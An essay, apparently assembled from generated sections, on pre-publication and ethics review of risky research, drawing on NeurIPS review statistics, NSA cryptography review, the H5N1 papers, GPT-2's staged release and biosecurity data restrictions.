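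### How reliably reviewers find risky papers

In 2021, NeurIPS moved to a checklist and expanded the ethics review. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) describe the process in unusual detail in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. They recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, even those likely to fail on technical grounds, because they wanted to educate authors more than to filter papers. Two ethics reviewers normally read each paper and discussed it with the authors and the technical reviewers. The few serious cases went to the chairs.

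Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. In the main track, the chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and all eight met them. They rejected one paper because they judged that its authors could not make the necessary changes in time. A separate datasets track, which joined the process late, rejected one more, partly for ethical reasons.

The flags depended heavily on who read the paper. Only eight submissions were flagged by more than one reviewer. The organisers had also sent 882 papers to two independent committees to test consistency. One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three, which is still more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance. Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged, 39 would have missed ethics review if only the other committee had read them.

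The ethics reviewers often disagreed as well. Based on figures from Bengio and colleagues, both reviewers saw a problem in about 39% of papers with two ethics reviews, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. Others had failed to flag papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, which the chairs found late in the process by searching for keywords.

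The conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions. These figures don't measure the effect of ethics review, because reviewers are more likely to flag papers they dislike, and many of those papers would probably have been rejected or withdrawn anyway.

The same problems returned in 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers but named no specific concern for 115. The ethics chairs read all 115 and found no apparent problem in 103. They also confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged dataset papers and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four. These recommendations were advisory, because the chairs of the dataset track made the final decisions.

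In 2023, NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper for ethics review. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flags among 13,321 submissions, a rate of 3.77%, down from 4.37% the year before. The chairs took the decline as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. Most of the decline came from the dataset track, where the rate fell from about 25% to 11% while submissions to that track more than doubled. This could be because the datasets improved or because reviewers became less inclined to flag them.

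| NeurIPS year | Submissions | Papers flagged or referred | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 referred | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged, by the 2023 chairs' count | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | No figure given |

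The 2022 chairs' own figures add up to 500 flagged papers instead of 474, a discrepancy that neither account explains.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The basic procedure has changed little. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* describe ethics review as a second round for papers flagged during technical review. In 2025, NeurIPS again told reviewers to flag questionable papers, and ethics reviewers then joined the committees assessing them.

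NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) called the conference's growth unprecedented. The main track alone received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290. If reviewers had flagged submissions for ethics review at the 2023 main-track rate of 3.2%, ethics reviewers would have had about 690 papers to read.

NeurIPS (2026) told ethics reviewers for that year's conference that it would not publicly label flagged papers, and that authors would see their ethics reviews without the reviewers' names. If a paper is accepted, its authors may publish those reviews. NeurIPS also mentioned past cases in which authors were given guidance and invited to revise and resubmit their paper. Keeping the flag private protects authors from suspicion and avoids advertising a paper as dangerous. But outsiders will see ethics reviews only for accepted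 papers whose authors agree to publish them, so they will learn least about the papers that the conference stopped.

### What conference reviewers look for

An ethics flag at NeurIPS rarely concerns a paper's potential to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. In 2021, the most common categories were inappropriate applications, with 52 papers, and privacy and security, with 51. Plagiarism and other lapses of research integrity came next. By 2023, discrimination and bias was the most common category in the main track, with 122 papers. The ethics reviewers mostly dealt with consent, copyright, the treatment of paid data workers, and datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

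Some of the ethics reviewers' cases were closer to dual-use research. In 2021 they criticised researchers for attacking publicly deployed systems without properly warning the organisations responsible, and for presenting text and image generators with too little thought about disinformation. The 2024 guidelines list "safety and security" among eight areas of risk. But a reviewer has little reason to flag a more efficient training method, since it suggests no particular misuse. Conference ethics review therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone could restrain capability research this way.

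At the 2021 conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (NAACL), the organisers accepted six papers conditionally after ethics review and rejected one. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the program chairs wrote that the review was highly valuable but very hard to do well, partly because it forced last-minute decisions. They concluded that a conference committee was the wrong group to do it and that most of the work should happen before submission.

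ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing service, lists dual use as a possible ethical issue in its *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* and asks reviewers to suggest how the authors could address each problem they find. To limit mistaken flags, the service now warns in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that many reviewers flag a paper only because it lacks a section on ethics or limitations, which does not justify a full ethics review.

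### Stanford's review of grant proposals

Stanford University moved the review to the start of a project, as NAACL's chairs would have preferred. Its Ethics and Society Review covers a gap left by institutional review boards, the committees that protect people who take part in experiments. Under US rules, those boards are not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. A board may therefore approve a project that is safe for its volunteers even if the finished system would endanger other people.

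The Stanford review began with a grant programme for AI research. Applicants wrote a statement of the risks their project posed to society, or to groups within it, and committed to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes. Applicants received no money until they had completed the process.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, evaluated its first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. In their survey, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Few researchers responded, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised concerns about harms to minority groups, the choice of people consulted about the research, dual use and the make-up of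 datasets.

The researchers reported these results themselves, there was no comparison group, and "influenced" could mean anything from adding a paragraph to running a different experiment. Still, the panel could ask for changes while they were still easy to make, and the applicants had a reason to listen.

### What researchers think of pre-publication review

Whether such a system could spread depends partly on whether researchers want it. Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked them in September and October 2019, before NeurIPS introduced its requirement. Their survey for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* went to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning, and 524 completed at least part of it.

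Survey respondents rated how far they agreed, "taking into account the cost", with this statement: "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review." Of the 373 people with recorded answers, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat), 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% did not know.

The survey's definition covered work with some chance of adverse impact. It required a discussion that included the lead and senior authors, lasted at least an hour and could lead to a real decision, such as leaving out part of the research, but it did not require anyone from outside the team. A respondent could therefore have agreed while imagining an hour's conversation among the authors, which is much milder than giving an outsider power over the paper.

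People who knew more about AI safety research favoured review more, as did people who wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. Both associations held when Zhang and colleagues included both factors in the same model, with coefficients of 0.15 and 0.25 on a scale of agreement from −2 to 2. The associations are modest, and they do not show that teaching people about safety would change their minds.

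Of the same researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A reviewer would therefore meet less resistance when asking authors to withhold a model's weights than when asking them to withhold a description of their methods. The survey may not represent company researchers well, because respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. Researchers' views may also have changed since 2019.

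### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI, reversed the usual presumption in favour of publication. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication promised a particular safety benefit. He worried about speeding up AI development, and he wanted researchers to follow an idea without asking at every step whether it would be safe to share.

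Under this policy, MIRI's researchers could keep their work private without giving a reason, but had to justify publishing it. Donors could no longer assess much of the institute's technical work, potential recruits could not read it, and other scientists could not correct it or build on it. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the main research programme it had been keeping private had largely failed. Other groups could not learn much from that failure because they did not know in detail what MIRI had tried.

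In 2024 the institute began to prioritize communication with the public and policymakers over technical research. Such communication is useful only if people read it, so a non-disclosure rule now applies to much less of the institute's work.

Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI alignment, published its own policy in July 2022. Its leaders wanted to avoid spreading ideas that would speed up AI capabilities. They sorted information into three levels: secret, for named individuals; private, for particular groups; and public, for everyone. The policy restricted what employees could tell each other as well as what they could publish. A colleague who was not named could not find a mistake in secret work or notice that she was solving the same problem.

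Conjecture turned to a different research programme in 2023. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly a company still applies rules like these, because they would need to see the work it has kept secret.

### Do norms bind only the willing?

A common objection to publication norms is that they restrain careful researchers and leave careless ones free to publish. The MIRI and Conjecture policies illustrate this problem. Both organisations already feared that their work might be dangerous, and both accepted the disadvantages of withholding it. Their rules did nothing to stop a larger group from finding and publishing the same result. The survey results also support the objection, since the people most in favour of review tended to be those who already cared about safety, while a third of respondents opposed it.

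Careful researchers may lose ground to less careful ones. Partnership on AI described two hypothetical cases that involve ordinary incentives. In one, a group delays a release until it has found ways to limit the harm, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without such safeguards. In the other, a talented young researcher avoids employers with a review process because publishing everything is better for a career.

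The objection applies less to conferences and grant programmes, which can require even reluctant researchers to go through review because they control publication or funding. NeurIPS accepted 15 papers on ethical conditions in 2020 and 2021, and the researchers had to satisfy the chairs to get published, whether or not they agreed with them. Stanford's applicants had to go through review to get their grants.

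That control has limits. If a conference rejects a paper, its author can still post it online, and a company with its own funds does not need a university grant. The conditions may also fail to reduce the danger, since some of the papers accepted in 2020 needed only a revised impact statement.

Norms can still reach unwilling researchers through their employers, because an institution that adopts review can require it of all its researchers. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. The account comes from people who ran that process, and they did not report how much the new reviews changed.

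## What voluntary review achieved in cryptography and virology

Cryptographers and virologists tried advisory review before AI researchers did. From the early 1980s, American cryptographers could send their papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), which told them if it saw a danger in publication. In 2011 and 2012, a US government board advised on whether two journals should publish papers about bird flu. In both cases, the authors and publishers were free to ignore the advice.

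### The dispute over cryptography

The NSA deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. It had little competition from American academics until 1976, when Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography". The paper introduced the principles behind modern encryption. The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but it still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in *Stanford Magazine*.

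In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that papers on cryptography might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. NSA director Bobby Inman denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

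Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally publish. He said the university would defend Hellman if he were prosecuted, but could not pay his fine or serve a jail sentence for him. Two of Hellman's students let him give their talks, partly because the university could more easily justify paying a professor's legal bills. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid the conflict by asking the NSA which research areas to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

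The government did use its powers over patents. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the government ordered him to keep it secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The patent office did not tell him why, for how long, or whether he could appeal. After protests, the government lifted the order in June 1978.

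Inman went to California to ask the researchers why they wanted strong encryption, since the main buyers he knew of were governments and drug dealers. They told him that commercial computer systems would soon need it and the government would not provide it. A panel inside the NSA then gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law, but Congress and the Carter administration wanted less military control over trade and research, so he was left with persuasion. The courts might have rejected a law anyway, since a Justice Department memorandum had found that using the arms export rules to stop publication was an unconstitutional restraint on speech (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

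### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group with funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The group's members were mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

The group first considered a compulsory system, in which authors would have to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined the subject. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, and proposed the following procedure for a trial:

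1. The NSA consults the relevant technical societies and decides which areas of research to cover.
2. It invites authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submit them to a journal.
3. It promptly returns each manuscript with any changes, cuts or delays it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appoints two members, and the President's science adviser appoints three.
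5. The author and the journal decide whether to comply.

The NSA and the journal would read a paper at the same time, so review need not delay publication. The NSA's appointees held only a minority of the votes on the appeal committee, and even the committee's verdict was advisory.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls.

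### What happened to the papers

By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It saw a security problem in two, or about 4%, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, so at most two papers had to change. In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received, which leaves about 7% it did not approve (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989). The rise from 4% to 7% is not good evidence that the agency had become stricter, because the 95% confidence interval for two papers in 46 runs from about 0.5% to 15%.

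Many universities and company research departments took part, but some mathematicians refused because they saw the arrangement as a threat to the free exchange of ideas. The NSA disliked the precedent and worried about reviewing papers while journals were already considering them. Above all, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would get past it. A good record with 46 papers was little reassurance, because if one paper in 500 were a blockbuster, 46 papers would contain none about 91% of the time.

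The scheme also began too late for the results that mattered most. Diffie and Hellman's paper was already public, and so was RSA, an encryption system that still secures much of the internet's traffic. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed RSA, and after *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

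A dispute in 1989 showed that an objection could achieve little once copies of a paper were circulating. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented at Cornell, had written a paper at Xerox about fast, cheap encryption. Xerox showed it to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish the paper, but the NSA said it had no record of reviewing it. One of the colleagues Merkle had asked for comments gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant who objected to the restriction and sent the paper to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network. Gilmore had committed no crime, and Xerox did not sue him.

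Even Xerox's reason for holding the paper back is unclear. Gilmore said officials close to the company had told him Xerox feared for its business with the National Security Agency. Xerox's head of research called it "a business decision that had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure".

Pierce had already declared the voluntary system a failure in 1984 and wanted Congress to authorise limited compulsory review. The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. He also said that national security had suffered less damage than he expected. Strong encryption was on sale, but for a long time few people outside governments wanted it, so the NSA could still read more foreign traffic than it had predicted. Voluntary review contributed little to this outcome, which resulted mainly from low demand.

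Inman later changed his mind about the policy. After parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design were stolen, he said that if he could decide again, he would be interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. In terms of the earlier formula, he had underestimated *d*, the harm defenders could avert with the research.

### Pressure outside the scheme

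Alongside the voluntary scheme for journal papers, the NSA could influence cryptographers through their research funding. From 1977 it reviewed applications to the NSF for research on cryptography, although the NSF kept the right to fund them anyway. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, and suggested that they ask it for money instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The NSF eventually funded both men, but Adleman's grant required him to show the NSF any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them.

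Early review did not always work either. The NSA had approved an earlier NSF application from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". Stanford's review of AI grant proposals could miss a discovery in the same way.

The NSA also influenced which encryption people used. In the 1970s it wanted IBM to shorten the key of what became the national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the standard had 1/256 as many as IBM's original design. The NSA rarely objected to papers under the voluntary scheme, but most of what it did to limit strong encryption happened outside that scheme.

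### The two bird-flu papers

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed two manuscripts on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had submitted the other to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

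The board thought the results were important because they showed the virus could become a pandemic threat, but it feared that someone could use the details to cause a pandemic. In December it recommended publishing both papers without those details, which only selected scientists would receive, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The recommendation was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported.

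This compromise was hard to carry out because no secure system existed for giving the missing details to the people who needed them, and setting one up raised difficult legal questions. Another objection was that health officials in countries where the virus was circulating might need the information, and might stop cooperating with the United States if it appeared to be keeping useful research from them.

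In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened experts to discuss the studies. The authors presented unpublished data, clarified several points and revised their manuscripts. The US government asked the board to review the work again, and it met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members questioned the authors, heard from health officials and journal editors, and had access to new data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing.

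NSABB's members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers did not contain enough information for anyone to misuse them in the near term, and that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They warned that adding certain information to Fouchier's paper would change this assessment, and asked him to leave it out.

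The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could be used immediately and directly to cause harm. They doubted that it would soon help anyone track the virus, because mutations in nature might differ from those in a laboratory and existing surveillance was too slow. They also thought that focusing on the published mutations might distract health officials from more important ones. The two sides still disagreed after reading the same manuscript and hearing the same briefings.

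In April, NIH (2012) and the US health secretary accepted the recommendations and informed the journals. Both papers appeared in full later that year.

The review delayed publication by several months and led the authors to explain their work better, but it kept none of the disputed findings from the public. The board said the new information had "changed the Board's risk/benefit calculation", according to MDedge. Because it received the authors' clarifications, the data from nature and the security briefing together, outsiders can't tell which changed members' minds. The December recommendation might have been different if the board had seen the authors' extra data before making it. A reviewer of an AI paper can avoid some false alarms by questioning the authors first.

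The board concluded that institutions should identify dangerous projects early in the research rather than wait for a finished manuscript. The government issued a policy for federally funded work that same week.

### What low refusal rates show

Several scientific journals have since tried voluntary systems similar to the NSA's. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that this was "really the best anyone has been able to come up with". To judge such a system, an outsider would want to know how many manuscripts a journal received, flagged, changed and rejected, but even then a low rejection rate would be hard to interpret.

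It might mean that few papers were dangerous. Wallerstein described problem papers in cryptography as rare, and Inman's later view that the damage had been limited fits this explanation. But the NSA decided what counted as a problem. It judged papers mainly by their effect on its work of making and breaking codes, and a reviewer with other priorities might have flagged different ones.

Authors might also have censored themselves. Someone who expects an objection can leave out the sensitive part, choose a safer topic or never write the paper, and none of these decisions appears in the reviewer's figures. Davida told Markoff in 1989 that the NSA had "bullied the academic community", and other scholars thought its policy had discouraged research. Funding makes this harder to measure, because agencies often don't have to explain why they turned down a grant. The scheme's figures also cover only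 authors who chose to submit. If those who refused were also the most likely to write papers the NSA disliked, an approval rate of 93% would overstate the rate for the field as a whole.

Another possible reason reviewers rarely objected is that they had little power to enforce an objection. Hellman doubted that even a law would have kept cryptographers quiet, since they would "give 100 talks" before submitting a paper. A reviewer who knows this may object only when the author seems likely to agree. The bird-flu papers fit this explanation less well, because both journals delayed publication for months on advice they could have ignored. But NIH had paid for the research and supported the board, so the advice carried more authority than its legal status suggests.

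The figures from cryptography are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how many authors changed a paper before submitting it, and how often experts would have objected to papers that bypassed the scheme. A high rejection rate would also be ambiguous, because the papers could be dangerous or the reviewer overcautious.

### What carries over to AI

Some practical lessons apply to any field. The NSA got more cooperation when it reviewed specific papers and gave reasons than when its staff would not tell Hellman what to avoid. An appeal committee with a majority of outsiders would also suit AI, where a company's reviewers may object to a paper for commercial reasons. Authors can be biased too. Hellman later said he had listened to his ego during the dispute instead of working out what was right, and Aftergood pointed out that a researcher with a breakthrough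 wants people to know about it.

AI research is a much larger field than cryptography was when the NSA's scheme began. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. In 2025 the main track of NeurIPS alone received more than 200 times as many submissions. A reviewer of AI research could not read all of these with the same care and would need a way to select the few that deserve it. Cryptography outgrew its scheme as people found more uses for it, and AI already has far more uses than cryptography had when the scheme began.

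AI results can also be quick to reproduce. Repeating the bird-flu work required a specialised laboratory and strict safety precautions, so withholding details might have delayed a less capable group for a long time. An AI researcher may need only a description of the method and some computers. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dangerous information, argues that openness in AI makes copying relatively easy, as the students' replication of GPT-2 showed. Results that require enormous computing power are an exception, because few groups can afford to repeat them.

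The NSA also had an unusual reason to want publication delayed. Some of its coding machines dated from shortly after the Second World War, and it was designing others to last until 2030, so a published weakness could harm it for decades. An AI company that runs its own model can change that model much sooner, so it benefits less from a long delay.

Company research creates another difficulty, because an outside reviewer would see only the papers that a company had already decided to submit. The cryptography scheme and the biosecurity board dealt largely with academics, many of whom depended on government grants, but a few companies do much of the most advanced AI research with their own money. Wasil and colleagues report that Anthropic rarely published work on capabilities, because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress. The Xerox case is a better guide to AI than most of the academic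 ones, since the company insisted that publication was its own business and outsiders could not establish why it had held the paper back.

AI also lacks a single agency with expertise comparable to the NSA's in cryptography. The NSA made and broke codes itself, so its reviewers could understand a new paper and recognise a threat to their work. Wallerstein warned that governments would find it far harder to judge papers in other fields. In AI, much of the comparable expertise is in the companies that build the leading models, and harms as varied as cyberattacks and disinformation require different specialists. The NSA also had a conflict of interest, because it had its own reasons for wanting other people's encryption to be weak. An AI company asked to review a rival's paper would have a similar conflict.

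## Delayed, partial and restricted publication

When the US biosecurity board reviewed the bird-flu papers, nobody had a system for sharing the details only with selected scientists. Researchers have since tried several arrangements between full release and no release. These differ in what the authors withhold, who can see it in the meantime and what ends the restriction.

### The main options

An embargo delays publication of the whole work until a set date. Until then, only the authors' organisation and people the authors choose can see it. Google DeepMind, for example, reportedly places a six-month embargo on some papers. A set date is easy to follow, but it may come before anyone has fixed the problem the work describes, or long after attackers have worked out the result.

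With redaction, authors publish the work but cut the dangerous passages. Often nobody outside the team receives those passages, and the restriction has no end date. Redaction suits data hazards, but readers can't check claims that depend on the missing text.

In a staged release, authors publish a weaker version first and stronger ones later, and decide after each stage whether to continue. This works for a language model, which a developer can train in several sizes, but it would not work for a mathematical proof.

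With restricted access, only vetted people get the sensitive parts of the work, and they usually agree not to pass them on. This lets some outsiders check the work, but someone has to run the vetting for as long as the restriction lasts.

In coordinated disclosure, researchers privately warn whoever can repair a flaw and publish once the repair is ready or a deadline has passed.

| Option | What authors withhold | Who gets it meanwhile | What ends the restriction |
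|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo | The whole work | The authors' organisation | A fixed date |
| Redaction | Dangerous passages | Often nobody else | Usually nothing |
| Staged release | The stronger versions | The authors, sometimes research partners | The authors' decision after each stage |
| Restricted access | Sensitive data, code or methods | Vetted applicants | A decision by whoever controls access |
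| Coordinated disclosure | The flaw, or the details needed to exploit it | Those who can repair it | A repair or a deadline |

Coordinated disclosure needs a deadline because a company might otherwise delay a repair indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker issues a fix in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports from researchers to companies, uses a default of 45 days.

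AI researchers have also adopted coordinated disclosure. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers, so the researchers only had to warn one company. Coordinated disclosure is harder when an attack works on many companies' models, because the researchers must warn all of them. It is also harder when the attack works on weights that people have already downloaded.

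### GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest of four versions. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

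| Date in 2019 | Model released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion |

The parameter count is the number of weights in the model. OpenAI first announced slightly lower counts for the smaller models and later corrected those figures.

OpenAI also gave research partners restricted access to the two largest models from May, and they studied how people might misuse the models and how to detect their output. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories on a ten-point scale. The full model's stories scored 6.91, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest model, which suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce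 propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, a rate the company considered too low for platforms to rely on the detector alone.

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, two Brown University students published their replication of the full-size model. They had no previous experience in language modelling and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. OpenAI had already withheld its own full-size model for 189 days and withheld it for another 75. During those 75 days, withholding it could hinder only people who did not know about the students' model or found it inferior.

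OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2, although none had yet published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination between developers was "difficult, but possible". The students showed that such coordination fails if even one capable group disagrees.

When it released the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It hoped that GPT-2 would serve as a test case for developers of more powerful models. Nobody can tell from this case whether the delay prevented harm, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February. Partners learned something during the delay, but because they had private access, they could have done the same research under a plain embargo. The public stages added a chance to watch how people used the weaker models.

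In 2020, OpenAI let customers send requests to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, over the internet but did not release the model's weights. Unlike the staged release of GPT-2, this allowed the company to cut off anyone who misused the model.

### Microsoft's protein-design study

Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues found that AI design tools could propose altered versions of harmful proteins that the software often missed. Computer predictions suggested that these proteins might still work, but the team made none of them, so the study does not establish how many would have been dangerous.

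The project began at Microsoft in October 2023. After finding the gap, the researchers quietly told the makers of screening software and other biosecurity specialists, and spent about ten months helping to develop and distribute patches. The updated software caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to keep their function, but it offers no protection when a supplier does not screen its orders.

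The paper describes the problem and the fix but withholds data and code that could help someone evade the checks. The authors sorted this material into tiers by hazard, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to it. Applicants state who they are and why they need the material, experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The arrangement lets IBBIS declassify material once it becomes less dangerous and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

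The problem was unusually well suited to private repair because a small number of software makers could fix it for many DNA suppliers, and the researchers could identify those makers in advance. Someone trying to warn everyone a fake voice might deceive couldn't identify those people in advance. IBBIS, the outside custodian, also has less reason than Microsoft to refuse access in order to protect a product or a reputation. But it still has to judge applicants whose intentions it can't see, and a scientist it refuses can't fully check the paper.

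### The proposal to restrict pathogen data

In February 2026, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting some biological data before anyone uses it to train an AI model. Their paper in *Science*, *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, covers biological AI models, which learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. The restrictions would apply to a narrow band of data that connects a virus's genetics to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. More than 100 researchers endorsed the proposal.

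One proposal would create five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay fully open. At the higher levels, approved researchers could work with the data in secure computing systems. The levels have no built-in expiry date, so a restriction would last until someone reclassified the data.

The case for restricting data first is that some model developers already leave viral sequences out of training data for safety reasons, but can't stop others from adding them back. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on public sequences of human viruses. This would have been harder if access to those sequences had been restricted.

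The same experiment shows the limit of the proposal, because a new rule can't recall public sequences that people have already copied. Restriction would work best for measurements that laboratories have not yet made, especially expensive ones that few groups can repeat. It would also burden health scientists who need those measurements, and people raised the same objection to restricting the bird-flu papers.

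### OpenAI's scientific results

OpenAI's releases in late 2026 are an example of delay for reasons other than danger. At the beginning of October the company put 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts online at once, and researchers struggled to cope with them. On 26 October it announced further results and tried "a new approach", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results.

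Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* describes how the experts recommended a different release method for each field. OpenAI published the mathematics for anyone to interpret. It also published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held belief that certain problems can't be solved much faster than by exhaustive search. A group including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis would write explanations. OpenAI gave the physics only to a group led by David Gross, which would decide how to release it.

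OpenAI said that the physics manuscript proved the existence of certain quantum field theories, the mathematical framework of particle physics. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, its models produced the first proof on 9 September and another on 18 September. Because the work was long and complex, OpenAI postponed release until it had a version of the first proof that a computer could check. OpenAI said it finished that version on 16 October, ten days before the announcement.

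AGMAI, a group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on releasing its results, objected to the arrangement. The day before the announcement, it had warned AI companies against giving selected people early access. It thought the practice let companies borrow the chosen experts' prestige and risked biased selection and needless delay, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式*, which relayed reporting by The Verge. AGMAI preferred that companies post their results on a preprint server, with formal proofs and an explanation of how they chose the problems, and pay for help interpreting them. After the announcement, it asked for the physics to be released immediately because the computer-checked version was complete.

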